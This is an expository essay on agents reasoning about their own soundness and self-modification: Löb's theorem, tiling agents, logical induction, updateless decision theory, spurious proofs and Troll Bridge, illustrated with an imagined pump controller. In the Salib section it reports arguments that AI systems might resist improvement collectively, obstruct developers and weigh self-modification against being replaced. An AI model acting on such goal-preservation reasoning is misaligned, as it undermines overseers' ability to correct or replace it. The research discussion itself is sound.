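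An objector suggests that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that keeping his word will be rational. Gauthier thinks this is unnecessary. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the person's life, including the actions it makes possible, such as giving an assurance that others will believe. By that standard, the farmer deliberates rationally when he keeps his word, so he doesn't have to become irrational to get his crops in. Gauthier argues that the objector's kind of rationality defeats its own aim when a better account is available, but he does not accuse the objector of any "inconsistency or incoherence of a strictly formal nature".

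Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's criticism of an earlier version of Gauthier's argument. That version began with the standard theory of self-interest and concluded that it is in our interest to believe a different theory. Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, its rival is false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications about what to believe are irrelevant. A similar point applies to evaluators, since the man can soundly judge that he should take the drug without endorsing anything he will think afterwards.

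### Temporary and permanent loss

The robber's victim expects to recover, so a defender of exclusion might say that the drug only suspends his agency. People accept a similar suspension when they have a general anaesthetic. Gauthier also had to deal with the distinction between temporary and permanent changes, because his theory originally compared only permanent dispositions.

Parfit tested Gauthier's theory by imagining a man on a desert island who trains himself to ignore threats so that nobody can enslave him. In a momentary lapse, his companion threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that the man should ignore the threat and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition. He later held that the man should do this only if he still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit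 replied that even if the disposition had saved the man's life years ago, that would be a poor reason to die now.

The obvious fix is to say that a disposition makes actions rational only while having it is good for the agent. Gauthier seemed to accept this when he discussed the robbery. Parfit thinks this restriction undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises, because being trustworthy may benefit people when they make an agreement but not when they have to honour it.

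The length of the loss matters in the same way to an agent considering whether to disable its evaluator. Imagine that an intruder threatens to wreck the pumps unless the controller hands over its access codes. Handing them over would leave the town with 20 units of water. The controller can instead scramble its evaluator in full view of the intruder, who then has no use for threats and leaves. If the evaluator recovers, the town gets 50 units, and otherwise it gets 15. When the probability of recovery is *p*, scrambling is worth

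50p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 35p

which is more than 20 if *p* is greater than 1/7. Now suppose that a scrambled controller could still follow a simple timetable and deliver 25 units without ever recovering. Scrambling would then be the better choice even if the loss were certain to be permanent.

When *p* is zero, the controller will have no later standpoint from which to judge its choice, but as in Sacrifice, it decides beforehand, while its evaluator still works. Permanent loss is usually much worse than temporary loss because an agent that recovers can correct its mistakes and pursue its goal for longer. In this example, the difference is 35 units of water without the timetable and 25 with it.

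### Whether AI systems would want to improve themselves

Omohundro also expected goal-seeking systems to have a drive to improve themselves, which can conflict with their drive to protect their goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the drive to protect goals will often be stronger. The standard reason for fearing advanced AI is that a more capable system with different goals could destroy its makers. Salib reasoned that if this is right, an AI should fear an improved version of itself.

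An AI could give the new version a copy of its objective function, the formula that determines what training rewards. This may not preserve the AI's goals, because training can instil a goal that merely accompanies the rewarded one. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. Given twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. In Salib's own example, an AI trained to make paperclips comes to value bending metal, and its improved version, trained on the same objective, comes to value casting it. The new version would be a disaster by the first one's standards, even though it makes more paperclips.

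The AI can't easily copy its real goals either, since they are scattered across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read. Even a system with a perfect copy could become a rival if the goal refers to the AI that has it, such as maximising the metal that *it* bends. Salib asks only whether goals survive the change and sets aside whether the improved system would be the same agent.

He expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to reliably give a successor their own goals. Recognising the danger seems easiest, because most people can follow the argument while very few can advance the state of the art in AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get what they want. He adds that they might resist improvement collectively, perhaps by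 showing one another their code.

One objection is that many improvements would not change an AI's goals. An AI might gain a lot from faster processors, more memory or a better search tool without any further training. Salib grants that faster hardware is relatively safe. He replies that obtaining it could require conspicuous projects, such as building a chip factory, and that a very large increase in speed might itself produce new goals. Only the second reply gives the AI a reason to fear the result, since the first is about whether people would notice. An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shares it, in which case Salib's argument would apply least to some of the more dangerous systems.

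The prediction also depends on who makes the decision. Salib accepts that developers may keep improving AI whatever the systems prefer, and will probably stop running old models once they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct their developers, but it could equally be a reason for an AI to risk improving itself. Suppose that, if left unchanged, the controller would deliver 60 units, while an improved version would deliver 200 if it kept the same goal and none if it didn't. Improvement is worth the risk if the chance of keeping the goal is above 30 per cent. If the engineers are about to install a replacement that would deliver only 10 units, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. Salib also allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with its highest priorities.

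## What an agent can prove or believe about its own soundness

Salib's AI would accept an improved version of itself if it could check that the new version shared its goals. To rely on that check, it must trust the reasoning behind it. The exclusion argument requires the same trust, because the pump controller has only its present evaluator to judge which actions would leave it with a broken one. Logicians have known since the 1930s that there are limits on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

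### Gödel's second theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can describe its own proofs because a number can encode a list of symbols. "There is a proof of P" then becomes a statement about numbers, which logicians write as □P.

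A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem (1931) that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The quickest way to prove this uses Löb's theorem: if a theory T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction.

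1. "T is consistent" means that T does not prove ⊥, which we write as ¬□⊥.
2. "Not X" is equivalent to "X implies a contradiction", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥.
3. Suppose T proves this. Then Löb's theorem applies with ⊥ in place of P.
4. So T proves ⊥, which makes T inconsistent.

Löb's theorem is the surprising part, because □P → P looks harmless. It says only that if P has a proof, P is true. The proof uses a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P":

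1. By the construction of L, T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable, and so is □L, because T can verify any proof it has. Together they make P provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
3. We assumed that T proves □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
4. That is what L says. So T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 give P.

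An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency is therefore no reason to trust it, just like the score of 1,000 that Rewrite's evaluator gives itself. If the controller found such a proof in its own theory, it would have discovered that the theory was inconsistent.

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic. But an agent that relies on this proof must trust set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Dan Willard has constructed weak arithmetics that prove their own consistency, but they give up the ability to prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

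Gödel's theorem applies to theories, not to agents as such. It is a problem for an agent that insists on a proof before it trusts its own reasoning. It is not a problem for a controller that follows a timetable and proves nothing, because that controller has no consistency statement to prove. A proof of consistency also would not show that an evaluator works, since the evaluator that Rewrite installs would pass the same test.

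### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent of this kind in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, describes agents whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at workshops run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group.

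Suppose the pump controller reasons in a theory T and takes an action *b* only if T proves "if I do *b*, then G", where G is the statement that the town never runs dry. The controller is considering a faster replacement that has the same rule, theory and goal. We would expect the controller to approve the replacement.

1. By reading the replacement's code, the controller can prove that if the replacement does *b*, then T proves *b* → G.
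2. To approve the replacement, the controller needs to conclude that if the replacement does *b*, then G.
3. So it needs to prove □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G), for every action *b* that the replacement might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions for which it already proves *b* → G.

The controller therefore has to prove in advance that each of the replacement's possible actions is safe. It cannot rely on knowing that the replacement will look for a proof before it acts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

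The requirement is severe because a replacement is usually worth building only if it can work out things that the old controller can't. Fallenstein and Soares use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a successor whose actions one cannot predict in detail, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write the thoughts of characters much more intelligent than himself. A chess player can be confident that a stronger program will win without knowing which moves it will play. An agent that builds a better reasoner needs that sort of confidence, but Löb's theorem rules out the obvious way to get it by proof.

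Some critics doubt that this matters to engineers, since programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs even though no general method can decide such facts for all programs. The controller's engineers might well verify that its replacement never opens two valves at once. If they can verify the replacement's behaviour directly, they don't need to infer that a statement is true because the replacement proved it. The obstacle appears when the case for a successor rests on the successor's own proofs.

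### Escapes and what they cost

An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor does. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A controller that reasons in T₃ can approve a replacement that reasons in T₂, because T₃ proves that T₂'s conclusions are true. The T₂ controller can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The sequence ends there, because T₀ cannot prove that its own conclusions are true, so a T₀ controller cannot approve another one. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred replacements instead of three, but each new controller still uses a weaker theory than the one before it, even though it was built to be a better reasoner.

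If we add axioms to T saying that whatever T proves, with these axioms included, is true, then by Löb's theorem T proves everything. Subtler forms of self-trust avoid this inconsistency but can still go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the controller must clean a filter at some point, and any day will do. Today it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's controller, which will act only on a proof that someone eventually cleans the filter. Today's controller trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the filter will get cleaned, and it waits. Every later controller reasons the same way, so none of them ever cleans the filter.

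In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares study these problems in an agent with two parts. A complicated part suggests actions, and a simple part carries out a suggestion only if it comes with a proof of safety. This allows the complicated part to be arbitrarily clever and opaque. But when it suggests a new version of the simple part, the proof must get past the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares treat formal logic as a toy model, and expect a realistic agent to be uncertain about logical facts as well as empirical ones.

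The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed weakening what an agent must establish before it acts. In a simple version, which Fallenstein described in 2013 and Weaver did not consider sufficient, the agent may act if it proves that the action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. If the agent finds a trustworthy theorem-prover that has displayed a useful lemma, it can prove that the lemma is provable and act on that. The difficulty returns if the theorem-prover applies the same relaxed standard and doesn't display how many layers of "provable" it used. The agent then knows that some number of layers would be enough, but not which number.

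Weaver's full proposal, in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), adds a predicate, "assertible", to arithmetic. The theory can establish that its own theorems are assertible, and an agent may have a licence to act when it is assertible that the action is safe. The theory avoids Löb's theorem because it does not allow the general step from "P is assertible" to P, but this also limits what it can prove. For the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", the theory proves that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too, but it cannot prove that the sentence is not assertible. An agent with Weaver's licence can approve a successor like itself, but the licence is weaker than a proof that the action is safe.

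### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also give up on certainty. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in the same year how far a reasoner's beliefs about its own probabilities can go without contradiction. If it gives a sentence φ a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it can be certain that its probability for φ lies between *a* and *b*:

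if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

An agent can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. The small remaining uncertainty blocks the paradox posed by the sentence "This sentence has probability less than 1". No computer could run the construction that shows this.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones it has not yet settled, such as "this program will eventually halt". A computer can run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. Each day the algorithm assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to each sentence on a growing list. If these probabilities are used as prices for bets on the sentences, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities may be inconsistent on any given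 day, but no such strategy can exploit the inconsistencies for ever.

One of their theorems concerns self-trust. Let Pₙ(φ) be the algorithm's probability for φ on day *n*, Eₙ its expected value for a quantity on that day, and *f*(n) some later day. Choose a sentence φₙ and a threshold pₙ for each day, both by an efficient procedure, and a small margin δₙ > 0. Let Iₙ be 0 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is at most pₙ, let it be 1 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is above pₙ + δₙ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Then

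Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ)

where 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

The algorithm's current probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 0.9, is already about 0.9 or more. Suppose the controller thinks there is an even chance that, after another month of calculation, it will be more than 90 per cent confident that a pumping program never deadlocks. It should now give a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to becoming that confident and being right. It can trust its later self in this way without knowing what the month's calculation will contain, which is the kind of trust Vingean reflection requires.

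The sloping part of Iₙ handles sentences that undermine themselves, such as "on day *f*(n), the algorithm will give this sentence a probability of at most 0.9". If the later probability were above 0.9, the sentence would be false, so a sharp threshold would make the later self look untrustworthy. The algorithm keeps the sentence's probability very close to 0.9, and the slope gives these cases little weight.

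The theorem has two limits that matter for an agent worried about corruption. First, it holds only in the long run and gives no day by which the trust must be in place. Second, it applies to P_f(n), the output of the algorithm as designed and correctly computed. If someone overwrites the controller's memory next week, P_f(n) for that day will be unchanged, but the machine in the pump house will report something else. The theorem therefore justifies trusting the results of further reasoning but doesn't show that the machine will do that reasoning.

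When the algorithm reasons about Peano arithmetic, it becomes nearly certain over time that arithmetic has no contradiction provable in fewer than a million symbols, and it does the same for bounds that grow with time as fast as any computable function. It can also have some confidence in the unrestricted claim that arithmetic is consistent, even though arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it. Because the claim is undecided, the algorithm's probability for it converges to a limit that may be high but is strictly between 0 and 1.

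### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

An agent that trusts its own beliefs may still choose to change how it makes decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) looked for conditions under which it won't, using expected utility where Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used proof. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the opportunity, the first does not prefer to modify the second. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions of the agent trust later versions with respect to modifications that could destroy those properties.

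Many familiar decision theories fail this test. In the *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to change itself, before the toss, into one that pays.

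Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) avoids this by judging each action from the standpoint of the agent's original beliefs, as something it might have committed to in advance. UDT 1.0 picks the best action for each observation separately, while UDT 1.1 picks a complete policy, one action for every possible observation, in a single calculation.

Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume a fair environment, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent effectively does and not on how it comes to do it. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without the modification. They find this short proof unsatisfying because an agent that fixes its whole policy at once never has to trust a later decision. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they want a theorem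 that covers an agent that cannot predict its own later choices.

UDT 1.0 is closer to such an agent, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button. Its memory of the first choice is erased before the second, but it knows which choice it is making. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. An agent with a coordination problem like this has a reason to tamper with itself, because if it could press green the first time and force itself to press green the second time, it would earn $10.

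The main theorem therefore needs several assumptions. Suppose the controller can weld a valve tonight, and that doing so would force it to run at high pressure tomorrow.

| Assumption | What it requires of the controller |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Welding changes only one later choice and cannot force another self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Welding is worth exactly as much as pretending to weld and then running at high pressure anyway |
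| Faith in joint argmax | The controller expects tomorrow's choice, whatever it is, to be at least as valuable as its half of the best pair of choices |
| Action coordination | It is certain that tomorrow's best choice taken alone is also its half of the best pair |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, though it may not know which action that will produce |

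The proof starts from fairness, which implies that welding is worth as much as pretending to weld and running at high pressure. That combination can't be better than the best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow. Faith in joint argmax means the controller expects to do at least as well as that best pair if tomorrow's action is the one in the pair, even without knowing what that action is. The last two assumptions imply that it will take that action. So some ordinary action tonight is at least as good as welding.

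This theorem comes closer to Vingean reflection because the controller relies on how its later self will choose, rather than on a list of what it will do. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption also allows the agent to *overestimate* the value of its later choices. All the probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, so a controller with unlimited but unjustified confidence in its later judgement could satisfy the assumption, trust itself and leave itself unchanged.

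Demski had given up on the proof-based approach by the time he posted *Seeking Collaborators*, which asked for help with this research. In the discussion under the post, he says probabilistic results look strong enough and the solutions they need are less suspicious. He also thinks it is better to prove properties of the whole system, and then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong, than to try to prove each action safe. The post mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. Combining logical induction with updatelessness has proved hard, however, because UDT acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary because it has done little computation.

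### Actions that might disturb the agent

*Understanding Trust* puts self-modifying actions in a separate class and assumes they always work as intended. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski regards this as an incremental improvement, but it describes the pump house much better, because running the pumps hard heats the processor and even a routine software update can go wrong.

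It also leaves exclusion with the same problem as in the lightning example, where lightning may strike the pump house whatever the controller does. Actions are only more or less likely to end the controller's agency, so there is no natural class of agency-ending actions to delete.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 theorem that appears not to have been peer reviewed, tries to remove the theorem's most demanding assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices by some amount ε. This error does not grow over the course of the proof, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error tends to zero, given further conditions. One of them is that the agent's choice in one situation carries no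 information about its choice in another. The paper proposes replacing that condition with a weaker one, or with a requirement that the agent explore.

An average error that tends to zero does not rule out a permanent mistake. Suppose the controller misjudged a self-modification on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 days it would have made 100 mistakes, an average of 1 in 100, and it would keep making them even as the average fell further. If one of them destroyed the evaluator, there would be no later days to average over. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never reaches a point when it has seen all the consequences. It also can't explore by trying Rewrite once and then going back.

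*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) approaches the same difficulty from the theory of computation. It finds that agents that accept a modification only after verifying it face a gap in verification that a better proxy for quality can't close on its own. Its constructions use Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own description. In a simple example of the technique, a proposed new pump program runs the controller's checker on itself. It floods the town if the checker approves it and runs the pumps perfectly if the checker rejects it. Any checker that always reaches a verdict misjudges this program. The remedy is to limit the computation, for instance by restricting proposals to a finite list and bounding how long the evaluation may run. This is practical for an engineer, but the guarantee then covers only the modifications on the list.

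### What the controller may claim

The controller can prove that if everything its theory proves is true, then a replacement that acts only on the theory's proofs of safety will be safe. It can't prove, within that theory, that everything the theory proves is true. It can also estimate the probability that it is sound from its record, checks by engineers and agreement with instruments it does not control. A well-tested controller might reasonably put this at 99.9 per cent. But it makes that estimate with the same reasoning whose soundness is in question, so outside checks matter more than its own report.

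That is enough for most decisions but not for the exclusion argument as McFadzean first presented it, which needs a yes-or-no verdict on each change. An agent uncertain of its own soundness can at best assign a probability to "yes", with some doubt about whether it is applying the test correctly. It must then decide how much risk to accept, which brings back the thresholds and trade-offs that exclusion was supposed to avoid. The Troll Bridge problem shows a different error in reasoning about soundness, in which an agent treats a harmless action as proof of the agent's own inconsistency.

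Tiling theorems do not fill the gap, because they show only that, under the stated assumptions, no self-modification is *strictly* better than the best ordinary action. A tie is still possible, so an agent may modify itself if it loses nothing by it. If an assumption fails, the agent may strictly prefer to modify itself, as in the two-button game or Parfit's robbery.

The theorems address whether an agent gains by forcing its later choices when it could simply make them, so they don't cover Sacrifice. Sacrifice is attractive because it delivers extra water, which the controller could not deliver if it only pretended to use up its power reserve. A controller could therefore trust all its future decisions and still prefer Sacrifice for the water, even though it would make no decisions afterward.

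Demski and colleagues also apply their definition of trust to an AI system's attitude to people. They ask whether an AI would prefer to interfere when a human tries to modify it or shut it down. An AI that trusts its engineers in this sense would have no such preference, so the same condition that keeps an agent from altering its own reasoning would also keep it from interfering with its shutdown.

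## Inferring one's own incoherence from a possible action

An agent can reject an action because of its effects, as the pump controller does when it compares the 5 units of water from Rewrite with the 60 from Continue. An agent that reasons about itself can also reject an action because of what choosing it would reveal about the agent. A controller might think, "Only a faulty controller would open that valve, so if I open it, I must be faulty." The exclusion argument is close to this inference, since the alleged incoherence of choosing an action becomes a reason to delete that action. Research on agents that know their own programs shows that such an inference can lead an agent to reject a harmless action and be certain it was right.

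### Choosing $5 over $10

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant give it a program with three instructions:

- Spend a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*".
- If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

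The agent should take the $10, but if its search is long enough, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
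4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no logical mistake, so the agent will not correct itself by thinking harder. The claim that taking the $10 leads to $0 is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

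The same quirk of logic can make an option look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a program that always outputs "Low". Outputting "High" would earn 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. Because the program provably never outputs "Med", one can prove that if it outputs "Med", it earns 3. A procedure that looks for the best provable result may therefore recommend "Med", although "High" is better.

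*5-and-10*, a wiki entry on the money problem, gives an informal version in which the agent assumes that it always maximises money. It infers that if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be more money than the $10. The agent thus keeps its assumption about itself and adjusts its beliefs about the world to fit.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and trust itself too little. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If it went right, it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences, so going right looks like a terrible idea to the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version, the right-hand option is the best one, but if the agent assumes that it takes that option, it would pay a significant sum to be reset.

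Suppose the pump controller normally opens valve A, which delivers 60 units, and that valve B would deliver 70. The controller believes that only a fault would make it open valve B and that a faulty controller delivers 5 units in total. It therefore values opening valve B at 5, keeps opening valve A, and never gets the evidence that would correct it. It has confused what might cause it to open valve B with what valve B does. Being uncertain about its own behaviour does not help, because it attributes any chance of opening valve B to a fault.

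### The chicken rule

Programmers can block the spurious proof by making the agent immediately take any action it can prove it will not take. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which describes an agent that can always find out whether a proof exists, makes this the first step of the agent's program. The post calls this "playing chicken with the universe", but it is usually called the *chicken rule*.

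The rule works as a threat the agent never has to carry out. If arithmetic proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, and arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent can still prove, from the rules of the game, that taking the $10 gets it $10. It cannot also prove that taking the $10 gets it $0, because the two results together would prove that it does not take the $10.

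The chicken rule conflicts with exclusion. If the pump controller's program excludes Rewrite, the controller can read the program and prove that it will never choose Rewrite. A chicken rule that covered Rewrite would then oblige the controller to choose it at once, so one program cannot contain both instructions. The designers could apply the chicken rule only to the actions that remain on the list. But then "if I choose Rewrite, the town gets 1,000 units" and "if I choose Rewrite, the town gets nothing" are both provable, because the controller never chooses Rewrite. The controller therefore cannot use proofs of this form to judge whether excluding Rewrite was a good idea.

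### The Troll Bridge proof

Sam Eisenstat discovered a related problem that the chicken rule does not solve, and Abram Demski presented it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. A troll watches a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up while crossing −10, and staying 0. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, so in the first version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

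The simplest agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise stays. Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10", and let □B mean that B is provable.

1. Suppose that B is provable, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof of "if I cross, I get 10". So that statement is provable too.
3. The agent cannot get both −10 and 10, so the two proofs combine into a proof that it does not cross.
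4. Arithmetic can also check the proof that the agent found and work out what the agent's program does with it. So arithmetic proves that the agent crosses.
5. Arithmetic has now proved a contradiction, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. We have shown that if B is provable and the agent crosses, it gets −10. In other words, if B is provable, then B is true: □B → B.
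7. Every step so far relies only on the programs of the agent and the troll and on general facts about proofs, all of which arithmetic can establish. So arithmetic proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.
8. The agent would cross only if it also found a proof that crossing is worth 10. By steps 3 and 4, that would make arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent stays.

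Demski's agent is slightly more complicated, because it looks for the best utility it can prove for any action. His written proof applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The steps above avoid this problem because step 6 removes that supposition before step 7 applies the theorem.

Staying is a reasonable choice for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski objects to its reasoning: the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure what would happen.

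Eisenstat's original statement, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and uses payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. He wrote it to refute Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could help identify the real consequences of an action. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

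He also explained where the reasoning goes wrong. The proof search causes the agent to cross, but step 2 reasons from the crossing back to the search, which Eisenstat calls "causally backwards". The inference is logically valid, but it doesn't show what crossing would cause. To predict an action's effects with a causal model, statisticians cut the links between the action and its causes, so that only the effects can change. Eisenstat's example shows that logic still lacks a good equivalent of this cut.

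### When the agent can weigh risks

We might expect an agent with probabilities to do better, since it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski's second agent assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes. It follows a chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and it stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

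Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent believes whatever is provable, so if it could calculate an expected utility for crossing, that utility was −10. Staying is worth 0, so it cannot have crossed to maximize expected utility. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if B is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem B is therefore provable. The agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, so it stays.

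The size of the loss doesn't affect this argument. Suppose that being blown up means a loss of only 0.000001. An agent that was 99.9 per cent confident of crossing safely should value crossing at about 9.99, and crossing would be worthwhile even if the chance of safety were only one in a million. Demski's agent still refuses, because it has proved that it will be blown up if it crosses, and so it doesn't weigh the small loss against the large gain.

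Making the agent cross when there is a tie doesn't help either. Demski changes the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses because of a tie, and the proof works as before. A critic could call this unfair to the agent, since the troll's rule now depends on the agent's program. Demski replies that the troll always punishes crossing for a bad reason, and that what counts as a bad reason depends on how the agent reasons.

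Learning from experience does not solve the problem either. Some learning agents occasionally act at random to discover what each action does. But crossing at random is also crossing for a bad reason, so in this version the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent does it. The agent can then reason that if crossing is provably bad, it will cross only at random or because of the chicken rule, and the troll will blow up the bridge in either case. The agent has therefore shown that if crossing is provably bad, then it is bad, and by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing is bad.

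Demski reports that an agent that gets its probabilities from logical induction may cross the bridge for a long time, reliably collecting 10 and apparently learning that crossing is safe, and then one day find the proof and stop crossing. He omits the derivation, so this claim has less support than the others. If he is right, a long record of safe crossings would not keep an agent from accepting a bad argument about itself.

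An agent that learns only from rewards and proves nothing about itself can escape the problem. If it initially estimates the value of crossing highly enough, it crosses every time and gets the reward of 10. If it starts out pessimistic, it may never learn to cross, but its pessimism then comes from its initial beliefs and bad luck rather than following inevitably from a theorem.

Designers of logical agents need the chicken rule to prevent spurious proofs, but the rule also makes the new proof possible. Demski considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to arguments of this kind.

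### Whether refusing is sane

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One restated its reasoning in a way that sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and I had better stay.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She therefore expects to bungle them if she moves the queen, so she doesn't move it. Her reasoning is circular, because the move looks insane to her only because she avoids it. She should have worked out what the move leads to before deciding whether it was stupid.

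The reader answered that people's skill varies from day to day, so someone who has just made several bad moves has good reason to avoid a plan that requires precise play. Demski accepted this, and also that a foolish-looking move can be evidence that more foolish moves will follow. He still objected to this reasoning when the expected later mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish. By the end of the exchange, he could imagine concluding that the proof-based agent was sane, but he thought the probabilistic agent was completely wrong. He has the better case about the probabilistic agent, because it can take risks and has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

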